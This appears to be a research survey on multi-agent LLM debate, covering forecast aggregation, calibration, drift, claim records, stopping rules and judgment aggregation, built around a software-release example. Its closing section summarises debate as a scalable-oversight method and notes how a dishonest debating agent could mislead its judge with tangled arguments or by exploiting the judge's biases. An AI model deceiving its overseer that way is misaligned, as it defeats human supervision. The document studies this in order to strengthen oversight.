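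In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) use a single parameter to set how far the average forecast is pushed toward 0 or 1, and they draw on data from more than 1,300 experts. Tammet and colleagues write this kind of rule as the average log-odds multiplied by a factor. For two forecasters, multiplying the average log-odds by 1.3 is the same as multiplying their sum by 0.65. Shrinking the sum is therefore the same operation as pushing out the average, and the right amount depends on how much information the forecasters share.

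When forecasters work together, their average forecast needs less adjustment away from 50%. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that the average for a team of "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, often needs little or none. Debating agents have seen one another's reasons, as members of such a team have, but they may not be well informed. Lichtendahl (2017) and three co-authors also consider when an average should move towards 50% instead.

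### Equal weights or learned weights

Two recent studies compared these rules on forecasts by language models that had not debated. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026) sorted 70 model forecasters into 16 groups whose members had answered the same questions about future events. Within each group, they tested whether combining two of the other models could match the best model's accuracy, measured by the Brier score. For the learned rules, they fitted a weight for each model on about half of the questions and tested the pair on the rest.

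| Rule | Pairs at least as accurate as the group's best model | Pairs at least as accurate as both members |
|---|---|---|
| Average with learned weights | 28.1% | 95.7% |
| Sum of log-odds with learned weights | 7.5% | 91.2% |
| Plain average | 6.2% | 65.7% |
| Plain average of log-odds | 4.6% | 61.5% |

Learning the weights helped both rules, and averaging probabilities beat combining log-odds. Part of that lead may arise because the learned average's weights need not add up to 1. If they add up to less, the rule lowers every forecast, which helps when models overestimate how often events happen. The log-odds version has no such adjustment. Adding more models made little difference. At least one combination matched the best model in 11 of the 16 groups with two models, 12 with three, and 11 with four or five.

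In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models about 94 questions that were settled only after the models' training data ended. The plain average of the models' probabilities had a Brier score of 0.313, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time, and the average of their log-odds did even worse. A single overconfident model can distort an average of log-odds more than a plain average. If one model gives 99% and another gives 50%, the plain average is 74.5%, but averaging the log-odds gives 91%.

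With weights learned from 160 earlier questions, the score improved to 0.241. Some of that improvement may only reflect forecasts moving closer to 50%, but AUROC also rose from 0.498 to 0.633, so the weighted forecasts were better at separating true statements from false ones. The largest weights tended to go to models whose errors differed from the others', rather than to the most accurate models, but this pattern is tentative because there were only 15 models.

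### Combining answers after a debate

A debate produces two sets of answers, one from before the agents read each other and one from after. Elahi and colleagues designed a procedure that chooses between them and then combines the agents:

1. Two agents answer alone, each with an explanation and a confidence figure.
2. Each agent reads the other's explanation and answers again, with a new confidence figure.
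3. A program corrects all four confidence figures, using a curve fitted to each model's earlier answers.
4. For each agent, the program keeps the first answer unless the second one's log-odds are higher by more than a threshold τ. It learns a separate τ for each agent.
5. If the two surviving answers agree, the program adds their log-odds. If they differ, it takes the more confident answer and subtracts the other's log-odds.
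6. It multiplies the total by w, also learned from earlier questions, and converts the result back to a probability.

Suppose τ is 0.5 for both agents. D answers yes at 70%, then raises its probability to 80%. Its log-odds rise by 0.54, so the program accepts the new figure. E answers yes at 70%, then moves to 75%. Its log-odds rise by only 0.25, so the program keeps E's original 70%. This leaves the 80% and 70% from the start of this section, which combine to give 90%, or 81% after shrinking with w = 0.65.

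Now suppose E first answers no at 70%, then switches to yes at 75% after reading D's explanation. E's confidence in its chosen answer has again risen by only 0.25 on the log-odds scale, so the program rejects the switch and keeps the "no". The system still answers yes because D is more confident than E, but with much less certainty.

| E's surviving answer | Average chance of a smooth weekend | Log-odds combined | After shrinking with w = 0.65 |
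|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, 70% | 75% | 90% | 81% |
| No, 70% | 55% | 63% | 59% |

If the program had accepted E's switch, the agents would have agreed at 80% and 75%, and the shrunk result would have been 83%. The choice between releasing and waiting therefore depends on the threshold. In the first row, it also depends on the exact value of w, because any value below 0.62 would bring the result under 80%.

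### What the procedure achieved

Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairs of open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, six pairs on each of five datasets. They measured confidence using both word probabilities and stated confidence, and also tried a variant in which, if one agent began far more confident, only the other read an explanation, for a total of 120 settings. The fitted w was below 1 in 118 of them, with a median of 0.65, so simply adding log-odds almost always overstated the evidence.

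Shrinking cut the average calibration error from 0.100 to 0.055 with word probabilities and from 0.112 to 0.063 with stated confidence. The ranking of the answers barely changed.

But much of this improvement only corrects error that combining the answers introduced. After an ordinary debate, the better agent's corrected confidence alone had a calibration error of only about 0.03. The combined figure separated right answers from wrong ones better, so its Brier score was lower than the better agent's (0.206 against 0.221 with word probabilities, and 0.202 against 0.214 with stated confidence).

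The procedure also avoided most of the accuracy loss seen in unrestricted debate. The table shows how weighted F1 changed compared with the better single agent. Weighted F1 is an accuracy measure that accounts for how well a system handles each label.

| | Unrestricted debate | Procedure, word probabilities | Procedure, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no reading questions | −4.8 | −0.1 | +0.5 |
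| Judging an author's stance (VAST) | −6.0 | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Judging an author's stance (EZStance) | −8.2 | −0.3 | −0.9 |
| Hate speech | −3.3 | +1.6 | +3.4 |
| College exam questions (MMLU) | +4.4 | +1.9 | +3.4 |

Debate helped on the exam questions, but using the procedure reduced the improvement. The other four datasets contain more ambiguous questions, and keeping the agents' first answers usually worked better on them.

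The debate seems to have improved the confidence figures very little. Elahi and colleagues also combined the two agents' first answers without any exchange between them. The full procedure typically beat this simpler version by only 0.08 percentage points with word probabilities, which could be chance, and by 0.45 points with stated confidence, measured by the area under the accuracy-rejection curve. Without the combination step, the procedure fell behind the simpler version by 4.1 and 2.1 points, respectively. Most of the benefit came from combining two agents' answers, which a company could do without a debate.

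### Where the procedure could fail

The correction curves, the thresholds and w all have to be fitted to past questions with known answers, and the company has only its dozen past updates for this. Elahi and colleagues had about 1,000 to 2,400 such questions for each of four datasets but only 195 for MMLU, where calibration error after shrinking was highest, at about 0.09 to 0.10.

A w fitted to two agents also does not suit three. If three agents share all their evidence, the right factor is 1/3. With w = 0.65, three agents that each give 80% because of the same report would have a combined probability of 94% instead of 80%. The experiments also covered only one exchange, and further rounds would probably make the agents' answers more alike.

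Results on MMLU may have been worse for another reason. Adding log-odds assumes that each option starts with a 50% chance of being correct, but on a question with four options the starting chance is 25%. If two agents independently choose the same option at 40% each, both have found evidence for it, since 40% is above 25%, yet the formula lowers the combined probability to 31%. Dividing out the base rate would give 57%.

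The threshold relies on rising confidence as a sign that an agent has learned something. But Prasad and Nguyen's debaters grew more confident on both sides of the same debate, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that confidence rose more in debates that ended with a wrong answer than in those that ended with a right one. In debates like these, the threshold would let through more errors than corrections.

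The test can also reject a justified drop in confidence. Suppose Agent A reads C's objection and lowers its confidence from 90% to 82%. With any threshold of zero or above, the new figure is rejected because it is lower, and A's answer is combined with the others at 90%. It might be better to accept a change when the agent can point to a new fact or a specific error, though nobody seems to have compared the two tests.

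### Ranges instead of single probabilities

A single probability doesn't show how far the agents disagreed. The average of the three original agents' estimates favours waiting, but the estimates range from 60% to 90%. The expected cost of releasing is $20,000 at 60% and $5,000 at 90%, compared with $10,000 for waiting, so resolving the disagreement could change the recommendation.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Agent Debate via Logical Credal Networks* (Lee, Yi and colleagues, 2026) computes such ranges from the agents' arguments. A program breaks the agents' reasoning into claims and records which claims support or contradict which answers. Each agent's model scores the answers, and the lowest and highest scores set limits on how strongly a claim supports an answer. The program then finds the lowest and highest probabilities for each answer that are consistent with all the limits.

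In their example, Sarah has three bags of four apples and buys two more. One agent answers 14, which is right, and the other adds the three numbers and answers 9. The probability range is 20% to 67% for 14 and 18% to 55% for 9, wide enough for the program to refer the question to a person. If the program has to choose, it scores each answer by the midpoint of its range minus β times the width. With β at 0.5, the right answer wins narrowly, by 0.20 to 0.18. Above 0.7, the wrong answer wins because its range is narrower, even though the larger penalty is meant as caution. Lee and colleagues found that values from 0.3 to 0.7 consistently did better than 0, which ignores the width.

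They report accuracy about two percentage points higher than with an earlier way of choosing among answers, but don't report how often their ranges were right. They also describe the main weakness of building a range from disagreement, which is that the range stays narrow and gives false confidence if all the agents accept the same false premise early on. If C adopted B's estimate on Friday, the range would shrink from 60–90% to 85–90% with no new information about the database. The round 0 estimates are therefore a better source for the range. The company could also follow the IDEA protocol and ask each agent for its own lowest and highest plausible values.

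### Referring the decision to a person

A system can also decline to recommend anything. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had three different models debate multiple-choice questions and give a probability for every option. They averaged these probabilities and used a method called conformal prediction to find a cutoff that the right option's average exceeded about 95% of the time on questions with known answers. For a new question, the system keeps every option above the cutoff. If one option remains, the system answers. If several remain, it passes them to a person, and if none remain, it sends the question for a full review.

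On 4,158 exam questions with ten options, the three models ended up agreeing on the right answer 3,434 times and on a wrong answer 586 times. The system also checked how much probability was behind each unanimous answer, and would have referred 81.9% of the wrong ones and 31.9% of the right ones to a person. About 15% of all unanimous answers were wrong, compared with about 4% of those it would not have referred, so agreement was much better evidence when combined with the probability check.

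The share of right answers referred unnecessarily varied a great deal by subject. In law, the system referred 97.5% of the wrong unanimous answers but also 95.9% of the right ones, so people would have had to review nearly all of them. In mathematics, it referred hardly any right answers but caught only 11.4% of the wrong ones.

A much simpler rule did about as well overall. It referred every question whose top average probability was below 95%, which meant referring 79.4% of the wrong unanimous answers and 26.8% of the right ones. The conformal method adds a shortlist for the reviewer and a guarantee that the list will contain the right option about 95% of the time, if new questions resemble the old ones. The guarantee is an average over all questions, so it doesn't mean that answers given without a referral are right 95% of the time. It also fails if the system stops the debate as soon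 as only one option remains.

Neither benefit would help much on Friday. From a shortlist containing both "yes" and "no", a manager learns only that the system is unsure. The method also needs at least 19 past cases before it can narrow the list at the 95% level, so with only a dozen past updates it would refer every release.

The company can still decide whether to refer the question by comparing costs. Suppose an engineer can rehearse the release on Friday morning for $1,000, and the rehearsal would reveal half of the faults that lead to a rollback, with no false alarms. The company waits if the engineer finds a fault and otherwise releases. These are the expected costs for each way of combining D's and E's estimates:

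| Chance of a smooth weekend | Release | Wait | Rehearse first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% (average) | $12,500 | $10,000 | $8,500 |
| 81% (log-odds, shrunk) | $9,500 | $10,000 | $6,700 |
| 90% (log-odds added) | $5,000 | $10,000 | $4,000 |

The three rules differ on whether to release or wait, but rehearsing is the cheapest choice under all of them, so the company can act without settling which rule is right.

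## How can the recommendation stay coherent from the first round to the last?

The company's recommendation contains more than a probability, and the rest of the text can be flawed even if the probability is sound. The agents may drift from the original question and plan a better test programme instead. An agent may change its position without a good reason, as when C switches to "release" because the other two keep repeating themselves. The final text may also contradict itself, such as by advising a delay after accepting every condition for a release. These failures have different causes, so a remedy for one may not fix the others.

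### When the discussion leaves the question

Becker, Kaesberg and colleagues (2025), in *Stay Focused*, studied what they call problem drift, a decline in the quality of the answer as agents gradually diverge from the task. They score the group's answer after every turn from 0 to 1 and subtract the previous turn's score:

change in turn r = score in turn r − score in turn r − 1

These changes add up to the latest score minus the first, so a debate has drifted if its latest answer is worse than its first. The measure doesn't check whether the agents are still discussing the question, so agents that leave the topic count as drifting only if their answer gets worse. Agents that stay on topic also count if they switch from a right answer to a wrong one.

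In the main experiment, three copies of Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model, took on different expert roles. They discussed each problem for seven turns and voted on a solution after every turn.

| Task | Worse after seven turns | Better after seven turns | Drifted at some point | Share of drifting debates that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 69.9% | 13.2% | 76.3% | 8.5% |
| Paraphrasing | 69.5% | 26.5% | 88.6% | 19.8% |
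| Summarising | 54.1% | 37.9% | 74.6% | 19.0% |
| Following precise instructions | 11.8% | 6.1% | 20.8% | 44.7% |
| Mathematics word problems | 4.7% | 3.8% | 8.4% | 39.1% |
| Yes-or-no questions needing several steps | 5.8% | 3.7% | 6.6% | 18.5% |

On all ten tasks in the study, more debates got worse than got better. The high figures for writing tasks may be inflated, though. Becker and colleagues scored those answers by their similarity to a reference text, so even a slight rewording could count as drift. On a multiple-choice question, the score falls only when a right answer becomes wrong. The design also encouraged drift, because 99% of the debates reached a first agreement within two turns but had to continue for all seven.

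Eight people read excerpts from 170 drifting debates and marked what had gone wrong, sometimes choosing several causes. They found a lack of progress in 60 excerpts, poor feedback in 45 and a lack of clarity in 43. Only 35 involved agents going off topic or ignoring instructions, so most problem drift happens without a change of subject. Agents with nothing new to add often proposed small changes anyway, and these accumulated. For example, a recommendation to release on Friday could become "release with extra monitoring" and then "improve monitoring before the next release". Each edit sounds sensible, but the company can no longer tell from the last version whether to release on Friday.

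Drift is hard to detect without an answer key. Becker and colleagues had the same model compare each turn's solution with the previous one and flag any decline. On exam questions, it caught 57% of the declines, but only 15% of its flags were correct. Its reported accuracy was 91%, but the other figures imply that declines occurred in only 2% to 3% of comparisons, so a detector that never flagged a decline would have been right about 97% of the time.

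Repairing the debates helped somewhat. When the researchers used the answer key to find the declines, an extra agent that commented on the discussion cut the number of drifting debates from 49.0 to 39.7 out of 373, averaged over three runs. Generating the bad turn again cut it to 35.7. The paper's headline reduction of 31% seems to come from a weaker model, Qwen2 7B. With the imperfect detector in place of the answer key, regenerating turns reduced Llama's loss of accuracy over seven turns from 4.65 points to 2.59, and the extra agent's feedback reduced Qwen's from 3.66 to 0.08. Even the repaired debates lost a little accuracy on average, so stopping earlier would have taken less computation and probably been no less accurate.

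A simpler precaution is to fix the question and the options before round 0. Fan and colleagues' prompts give the first debater the question, the options and its own initial answer again in every round. If it rejects its opponent's answer, it must choose another option from the list and justify the choice. Nobody seems to have measured the effect of this repetition alone, although Becker and colleagues suggest that a list of answers helped their agents stay on track.

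Before the debate, the company could set three options (release on Friday, wait until Monday, or rehearse first), along with the costs and the 80% threshold that follows from them. If an agent then proposes releasing to a tenth of the customers, the program can add that option to the list and have every agent assess it. Otherwise the agents may end up answering a different question without anyone noticing.

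### Making changes of position accountable

*BeliefShift* (2026), which deals with people's opinions over many conversations with a model, notes that drift and evidence-based revision look similar on the surface. In a debate, a program can make them easier to tell apart by keeping a record of each claim with its author, evidence and status. An agent that changes its answer must name the entry that led to the change. Otherwise, its round 0 answer stands.

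Such a record might look like this partway through the Friday debate:

| Claim | Agent | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every automated test passed | A | Thursday's test report | Accepted |
| The last dozen updates of this size caused no trouble | B | Release log | Accepted |
| Engineers cannot quickly undo the database change | C | The script that changes the database | Contested by A |
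| The database change is safe | B | "A agrees" | Rejected for lack of evidence |

If C now switches to "release", the record shows whether anyone has answered its objection. The record should also track how strongly each agent still supports its own reasons, because that support can weaken without a change of answer. In one of Qian's tests, a peer's objection lowered Qwen3.8-27B's most likely rating of its own earlier argument from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" in 46 of 55 cases, while its chosen answer hardly changed.

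Several recent designs add rules for handling claims. *Assay* (2026) keeps a ledger of claims about software built with AI, in which no agent may approve its own claim. If a reviewer objects, the claim's author must respond before anyone can issue another verdict, either by replacing the claim with a stronger one or by naming the concrete harm that the requested change would do. After three objections, the claim goes to a human. Each claim is also tied to the code it describes, so if that code changes, someone must confirm the claim again. If a developer edited the update on Thursday night, "every automated test passed" would no longer support a release until the tests had run again.

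*TumorBoard* (2026), a design for cancer care, has a critic look for missing evidence, outdated advice and overconfident wording. A challenged agent must supply new evidence, lower its confidence, revise its claim or ask for human review. The program also rejects circular support, where a claim serves as evidence for itself. This would stop agent A from citing agent B's confidence if B's confidence had come from A. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) applies a similar record to scientific peer review. In its example, one claim loses support when reviewers attack it and regains that support after the rebuttal, while the reviewed paper's authors concede another claim. Readers can replay each step under the same fixed rules.

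*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) describes the most elaborate version. Agents must change their positions one entry at a time instead of rewriting them from scratch. A separate model rules on every objection. If the objection succeeds, the agent must weaken something in its position. If the ruling is unresolved, the agent must record a new uncertainty. No claim may be stronger than its weakest support, so "the rollback will work" can't have a strength of 90% if it relies on a backup that the agent trusts only to 60%.

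This limit can still be too generous. If a rollback needs both a backup and a trained engineer, and each has an independent 80% chance of being available, the chance of having both is 64%, but the limit allows 80%. The strength of the overall position is, by default, the average strength of the agent's claims multiplied by n/(n + 1), where n is the number of claims, so it isn't a probability either. Three claims of strength 0.8 give 0.60, and nine give 0.72, even if the extra six add little. The program shows agents how much each kind of change would raise this score, which could encourage them to add unnecessary claims.

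A complete record also doesn't make the outcome neutral. Giovannelli and Kent ran debates about free will that started from the same positions, but they varied the standards used by the model that ruled on objections. An empiricist agent did better when only logic counted, and its opponent did better when only ethics counted. The experiments show that such settings have predictable effects, but the experiments don't measure accuracy.

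The Belief Engine stores an agent's stance as a running sum of arguments. When two arguments on the same side are very similar, it counts only the stronger one, so A and B could not move C by taking turns to mention the tests. Yang and colleagues compared agents using the engine with agents that were only told to reconsider their stance. After 15 rounds, two opponents that had started 1.5 apart on a scale from −1 to +1 ended 0.53 apart with the engine and 1.12 apart without it. The engine therefore produced more movement, all of it traceable to recorded arguments. The experiment did not test whether the agents moved towards the truth.

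### A test of checked changes

The best direct evidence for checking changes comes from *Where Reasoning Diverges* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2026), which used questions that require a chain of facts, such as finding a film's director and then that person's birthplace. Its program splits each agent's reasoning into single claims and finds the first point where the agents conflict. The agents debate only the steps up to that point. Another model call then proposes a corrected claim, with supporting quotations.

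The program accepts the correction only if it still addresses the question's subject and every quotation appears word for word in the source text. It adds an accepted correction to a shared record that later rounds can't reopen, and the agents continue from there. If a correction fails the check, the debate ends and the majority answer stands.

To test the check, Gao and colleagues took questions on which it had rejected at least one correction and reran them with looser rules.

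| Questions | Full check | Any explicit claim accepted | Every correction accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 59.8% | 50.4% | 48.7% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 54.0% | 51.2% | 50.9% |
| MuSiQue | 36.6% | 34.3% | 32.3% |
| StrategyQA | 73.5% | 61.8% | 61.8% |
| Average | 56.0% | 49.4% | 48.4% |

Keeping the majority answer was better than accepting a correction without support. The StrategyQA percentages are consistent with a sample of only 34 questions, but even without them, the full check beats accepting every correction by an average of 6.2 points. The complete method also had the highest average accuracy with each of the ten models tested, beating the best alternative by 1.3 to 6.5 points.

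The check can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but a genuine quotation may still fail to support the claim. The method also works best when someone has supplied the relevant documents, and no document can settle whether Friday's release will succeed. The company could still require an agent that changes its answer to cite a line from the test report, the release log or the database script, and a program could check that the line exists.

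Telling a model to give a reason is weaker than a check, because the model can nearly always come up with a reason. Hao and colleagues found that such an instruction can also block corrections along with errors. Nobody seems to have tested the full set of rules (a claim record, required reasons and a return to round 0) against an otherwise identical debate without them. The rules' effect on calibration is also unknown.

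Whether round 0 is a good default depends on how often debate repairs and spoils answers. Chang (2024), in *EVINCE*, which describes a way of moderating debates between two models, gives the condition in a September 2026 revision. If p is the share of initial answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that the debate repairs, and f the share of right answers that it spoils, then

change in accuracy = (1 − p)r − pf

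If agents start out 80% right and debate makes 5% of their right answers wrong, it must correct more than 20% of the wrong ones to raise accuracy. If they start out 90% right, it must correct more than 45%. The case for keeping the original answer therefore gets stronger as models improve. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), agents changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse. Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents made more corrections than new errors, so going back to their round 0 answers after every change would have lowered their accuracy. Going back only when a change is unexplained is a plausible compromise between these results.

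### Stopping when the answers are stable

Extra rounds give agents more chances to drift, so a program might stop the debate once the answers settle. *Multi-Agent Debate for LLM Judges with Adaptive Stability Detection* (Hu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical rule for deciding when to stop. Seven copies of a model judged statements or compared answers for up to ten rounds. After each round, the researchers counted how many copies were right on each question. They then fitted a curve to those counts to describe how accuracy varied across the questions.

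The rule uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, to compare the curves from successive rounds. For example, if the estimated accuracy was at most 50% on 30% of the questions after one round and on 33% after the next, the gap at that point is 0.03. The debate stops when the largest gap is below 0.05 for two rounds in a row.

This happened after two to eight rounds, depending on the model and the test. Accuracy was at most 1.03 points lower than after all ten rounds. But a fixed limit did nearly as well. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rule used four to eight rounds and beat a plain three-round debate by only 0.03 to 0.61 points, far less than the uncertainty in the figures.

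The rule also needs an answer key, because it counts right answers, and a set of questions to produce a distribution. The company could use it on old cases to choose the number of rounds, but not to decide when Friday's debate has settled. *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) proposes a rule that works on a single debate. A model scores the agents' agreement after every round, and a sequential statistical test determines when to stop. According to the paper, this rule is a way to save computation and doesn't improve an answer by itself.

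Models in a debate can settle on a wrong answer. By the second round, most of the groups that Hu and colleagues studied had settled with either all seven copies right or all seven wrong. On a set of sports questions, a simple majority vote among seven copies of Llama 3.1 8B was right 81.8% of the time, but the answer after the debate had stabilised was right only 73.7% of the time. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) likewise warns that small changes between rounds may mean agents are reinforcing one another's confidence in a false belief.

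Accuracy can depend on how the final answer is chosen as well as on when the debate stops. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trained a model both to stop a debate and to give the final answer. With Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy averaged 57.3% across five tests when the model did both, and 52.3% when it only chose the stopping point and a majority vote decided the answer.

A stopping rule for recommendations should therefore depend on open objections as well as on answers. *TumorBoard*'s debates end when no serious contradiction remains or the round limit is reached. In the Friday debate, if C has stopped arguing but nobody has shown that engineers can undo the database change, the final text should list the objection as open.

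### Moving from contention to conciliation

Chang's method adjusts both the tone and the length of the debate. Two models each give probabilities for the possible answers and argue for them. The program first sets the contentiousness of the exchange to 90% on its scale, to bring out alternatives. It tracks how far apart the two sets of probabilities are and how much information the models' answers share, while another component scores the quality of their arguments. As the answers move closer and the measures level off, the program lowers the contentiousness. The debate ends with a joint conclusion that includes arguments, counterarguments and a list of missing information.

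The final probability is an average weighted by argument quality. If A puts the chance of a smooth weekend at 90% with an argument scored 0.50, and C puts it at 60% with one scored 0.75, the result is

(0.50 × 90% + 0.75 × 60%) ÷ (0.50 + 0.75) = 72%

On 304 medical cases, GPT-4 paired with Claude 3 scored 87.5%, compared with 82.8% for GPT-4 alone. In the revision, Chang describes this result as an illustration rather than a test. It came from a single run, without a comparison to a vote using the same amount of compute or to a debate with a constant tone. Chang also withdraws an earlier theorem that pairing an uncertain model with a confident one is optimal. A mixture of two forecasts can be worse than the better one. For example, if the true probabilities are 90% and 10%, and one model predicts exactly those while the other predicts 50% and 50%, their average is less accurate than the first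 model's forecast.

The change of tone may do little. In Qian's debates, friendly instructions changed stated agreement far more than answers, so a conciliatory phase could make the final text sound more united than the agents are. The second model sees the first one's answer before giving its own, so a company using the method would have to collect separate round 0 answers. The measure of shared information needs many cases, so it can't guide a single decision about Friday.

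The list of missing information is useful even without the rest of the method. In the Friday case, it might include the result of a rollback rehearsal, which could change the advice.

### When majorities accept the reasons but reject the conclusion

A group can contradict itself even if every agent reasons correctly and nobody drifts. Suppose company policy allows a release only if the tests are adequate and the rollback works. During the discussion, B has come to doubt the rollback because nobody has rehearsed it. C has checked the rollback script and trusts it, but has found that the tests don't cover the database change.

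| | Are the tests adequate? | Does the rollback work? | Release on Friday? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent B | Yes | No | No |
| Agent C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A program that reported the majority answer to each question would report that the release meets both conditions but should not go ahead. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Voting on each character separately caused a similar problem in Wu and colleagues' logic puzzles.

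Changing how votes are counted does not solve the problem in general. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that no procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgments on connected questions like these if it meets three modest conditions: it accepts any consistent set of views from the members, treats all members equally, and applies the same rule to every question. Any remedy has to give up at least one of these conditions.

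One way to avoid the contradiction is to restrict the views that agents may hold. *A Possibility Theorem on Aggregation Over Multiple Interconnected Propositions* (List, 2002) shows that the contradiction can't arise if the agents can be placed in a line so that, on every question, all those who say yes stand on one side of all those who say no. If C doubted both the tests and the rollback, the order A, B, C would work, and the majority would match B's consistent views. No order works for the table above. A program can check whether such an order exists, but it can't create one without suppressing some of the agents' opinions.

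Voting only on the reasons gives "release", since a majority accepts each condition. The recommendation then follows from its stated reasons, but two of the three agents answered the company's question the other way. The result also depends on how the question is divided into conditions.

Voting only on the conclusion gives "wait", which follows the majority on the decision but leaves the group with no shared reason for it. It would be accurate to write that B doubts the rollback and C doubts the tests, but not that the group rejects either condition.

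The two rules also make different mistakes. Suppose each agent judges each condition correctly 70% of the time, with independent errors:

| What is true | Right decision | Correct when voting on reasons | Correct when voting on the conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | Release | 61.5% | 48.5% |
| One condition fails | Wait | 83.1% | 88.6% |
| Both conditions fail | Wait | 95.3% | 97.7% |

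Voting on the conclusion is the more cautious rule, because an agent opposes the release if it doubts either condition. When both conditions hold, the rules give different results 13% of the time. Which rule costs less depends on how often the conditions hold. Voting on the reasons would be cheaper if both conditions held in more than about 63% of releases, assuming that one failed condition always led to a $50,000 rollback and that the two conditions never failed together. The difference between the rules would be smaller if the agents' errors were as correlated as those of debating copies.

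A third approach is to have one writer read all the judgments and write a consistent account. The writer could decide that B is right to doubt the rollback, reject that condition and recommend waiting. This produces the most readable text, but the agents' votes no longer count equally, and the company depends on the writer's judgment. The writer may also hide the conflict by dropping one agent's reason.

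Asking for probabilities instead of yes or no avoids much of the problem. Suppose the agents give these estimates and treat the two conditions as independent:

| | Tests adequate | Rollback works | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Agent B | 90% | 40% | 36% |
| Agent C | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| Average | 75% | 75% | 54% |

These averages are consistent. Each condition probably holds, but the chance that both hold is only 54%, well below the 80% needed for a release. A writer can recommend waiting and explain why without claiming that the group has rejected either condition. The group must average each agent's estimate that both conditions hold, because multiplying the two group averages would give 56%. The gap is small here but can be larger when agents disagree more.

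### Recording dissent without making the advice vague

The final text may still lose the disagreement that the debate uncovered. A useful dissent note gives the dissenting agent's answer, its probability, its main reason, whether anyone has addressed that reason, and the evidence that would change its answer. The dissenting agent should write the note, since a second writer may reverse its meaning. *Stance Drift* found that models sometimes mishandled negations, that reversals were frequent in statements containing words such as "ban", and that changes to the prompt and output format only partly helped. Direct wording such as "wait until Monday" is therefore safer than wording with several negatives, such as "do not refuse to delay unless the tests are inadequate".

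As a check, a separate model can read the finished text and report which option each agent supports, and the program then compares that report with the record. Yang and colleagues ran a similar check on single replies, using a model that couldn't see the stored stance to rate the text. Its ratings correlated at 0.959 with the stored values. A summary of several agents' positions is harder to read correctly, so the company couldn't expect the same reliability.

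Conditions for reversing the advice need the same precision as the advice. "Reconsider if circumstances change" gives a manager nothing to act on. In the example above, suppose a successful rehearsal raised every agent's estimate for the rollback to 95%. The average chance that both conditions hold would rise from 54% to 71%, and the company should still wait. If new tests of the database change also raised every estimate for the tests to 95%, the chance would be 90%, and the company should release. The final recommendation could then read:

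> The release should wait until Monday. A Friday release requires both that a rollback rehearsal restores the database and that new tests of the database change pass. The chance that both conditions hold is about 54%, and a Friday release needs 80%. Agent B opposes a Friday release because nobody has rehearsed the rollback, and Agent C opposes it because the current tests do not cover the database change. Agent A disagrees and would release on Friday, with a probability of 90%.

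The note includes all the uncertainty, and the company still knows what to do. Nobody seems to have tested whether notes like this lead people to make better decisions after a debate between models, but they make the advice easier to check. On Friday morning, an engineer can run the rehearsal and the missing tests, and the manager will already know which results would justify a release.

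## Should a judge who reads the debate make the final decision?

Agents that both argue and decide have two conflicting jobs. Agent C should press its objection about the database, but it must also be ready to drop that objection to reach a recommendation with A and B. With a separate judge, A can defend "release" and C can defend "wait" to the end while the judge estimates the chance of a smooth weekend. C then can't lose the objection by giving way, and the inflated confidence that Prasad and Nguyen found in debaters need not affect the result.

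If the judge makes the final decision, the recommendation depends on someone both debaters are trying to persuade. The judge should have no stake in the outcome, so a manager who has promised customers the update by Friday would be a poor choice.

### Why a lie might be easier to refute than to tell

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate with a human judge as a way to help people supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two agents answer a question and take turns making short statements, and then the judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that lying is harder in this game than refuting a lie. If that is true, agents trained to win should learn to tell the truth, because an equally capable opponent would expose their lies.

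The judge doesn't need to follow the whole case. Suppose one agent states how many primes there are below about a million and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half is wrong, and the opponent identifies which half. The first agent then splits that half, and so on. After 20 splits they disagree about a single number, and the judge only has to check whether it is prime. Irving and colleagues prove that, if both agents debate optimally, a judge limited to quick checks can settle any problem in the class PSPACE this way. PSPACE includes the problem of finding perfect play in Go when the number of moves is limited.

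The Friday debate could narrow in the same way. C says that engineers cannot undo the database change, A replies that they can restore a backup, and C answers that restoring it takes nine hours. The judge then has to check only how long the restore takes.

Letting the judge decide works only if the honest agent can find the flaw, the judge can assess the last point correctly, and nobody can fake the evidence. The first condition can fail when a dishonest agent gives an argument so tangled that its opponent can only guess where the error is (*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, 2025). The original debate proposal also assumed that an honest agent could simulate an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents versions in which a polynomial number is enough. The second condition may fail because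 people tend to accept arguments for what they already believe, one of the main worries Irving and colleagues list.

Many practical arguments also don't depend on a single decisive step. For example, passing tests and a good release record make trouble less likely but don't rule it out. For such cases, Irving and colleagues suggest that debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. C could then refute "the tests prove that the release is safe", but not "the tests make a fault somewhat less likely".

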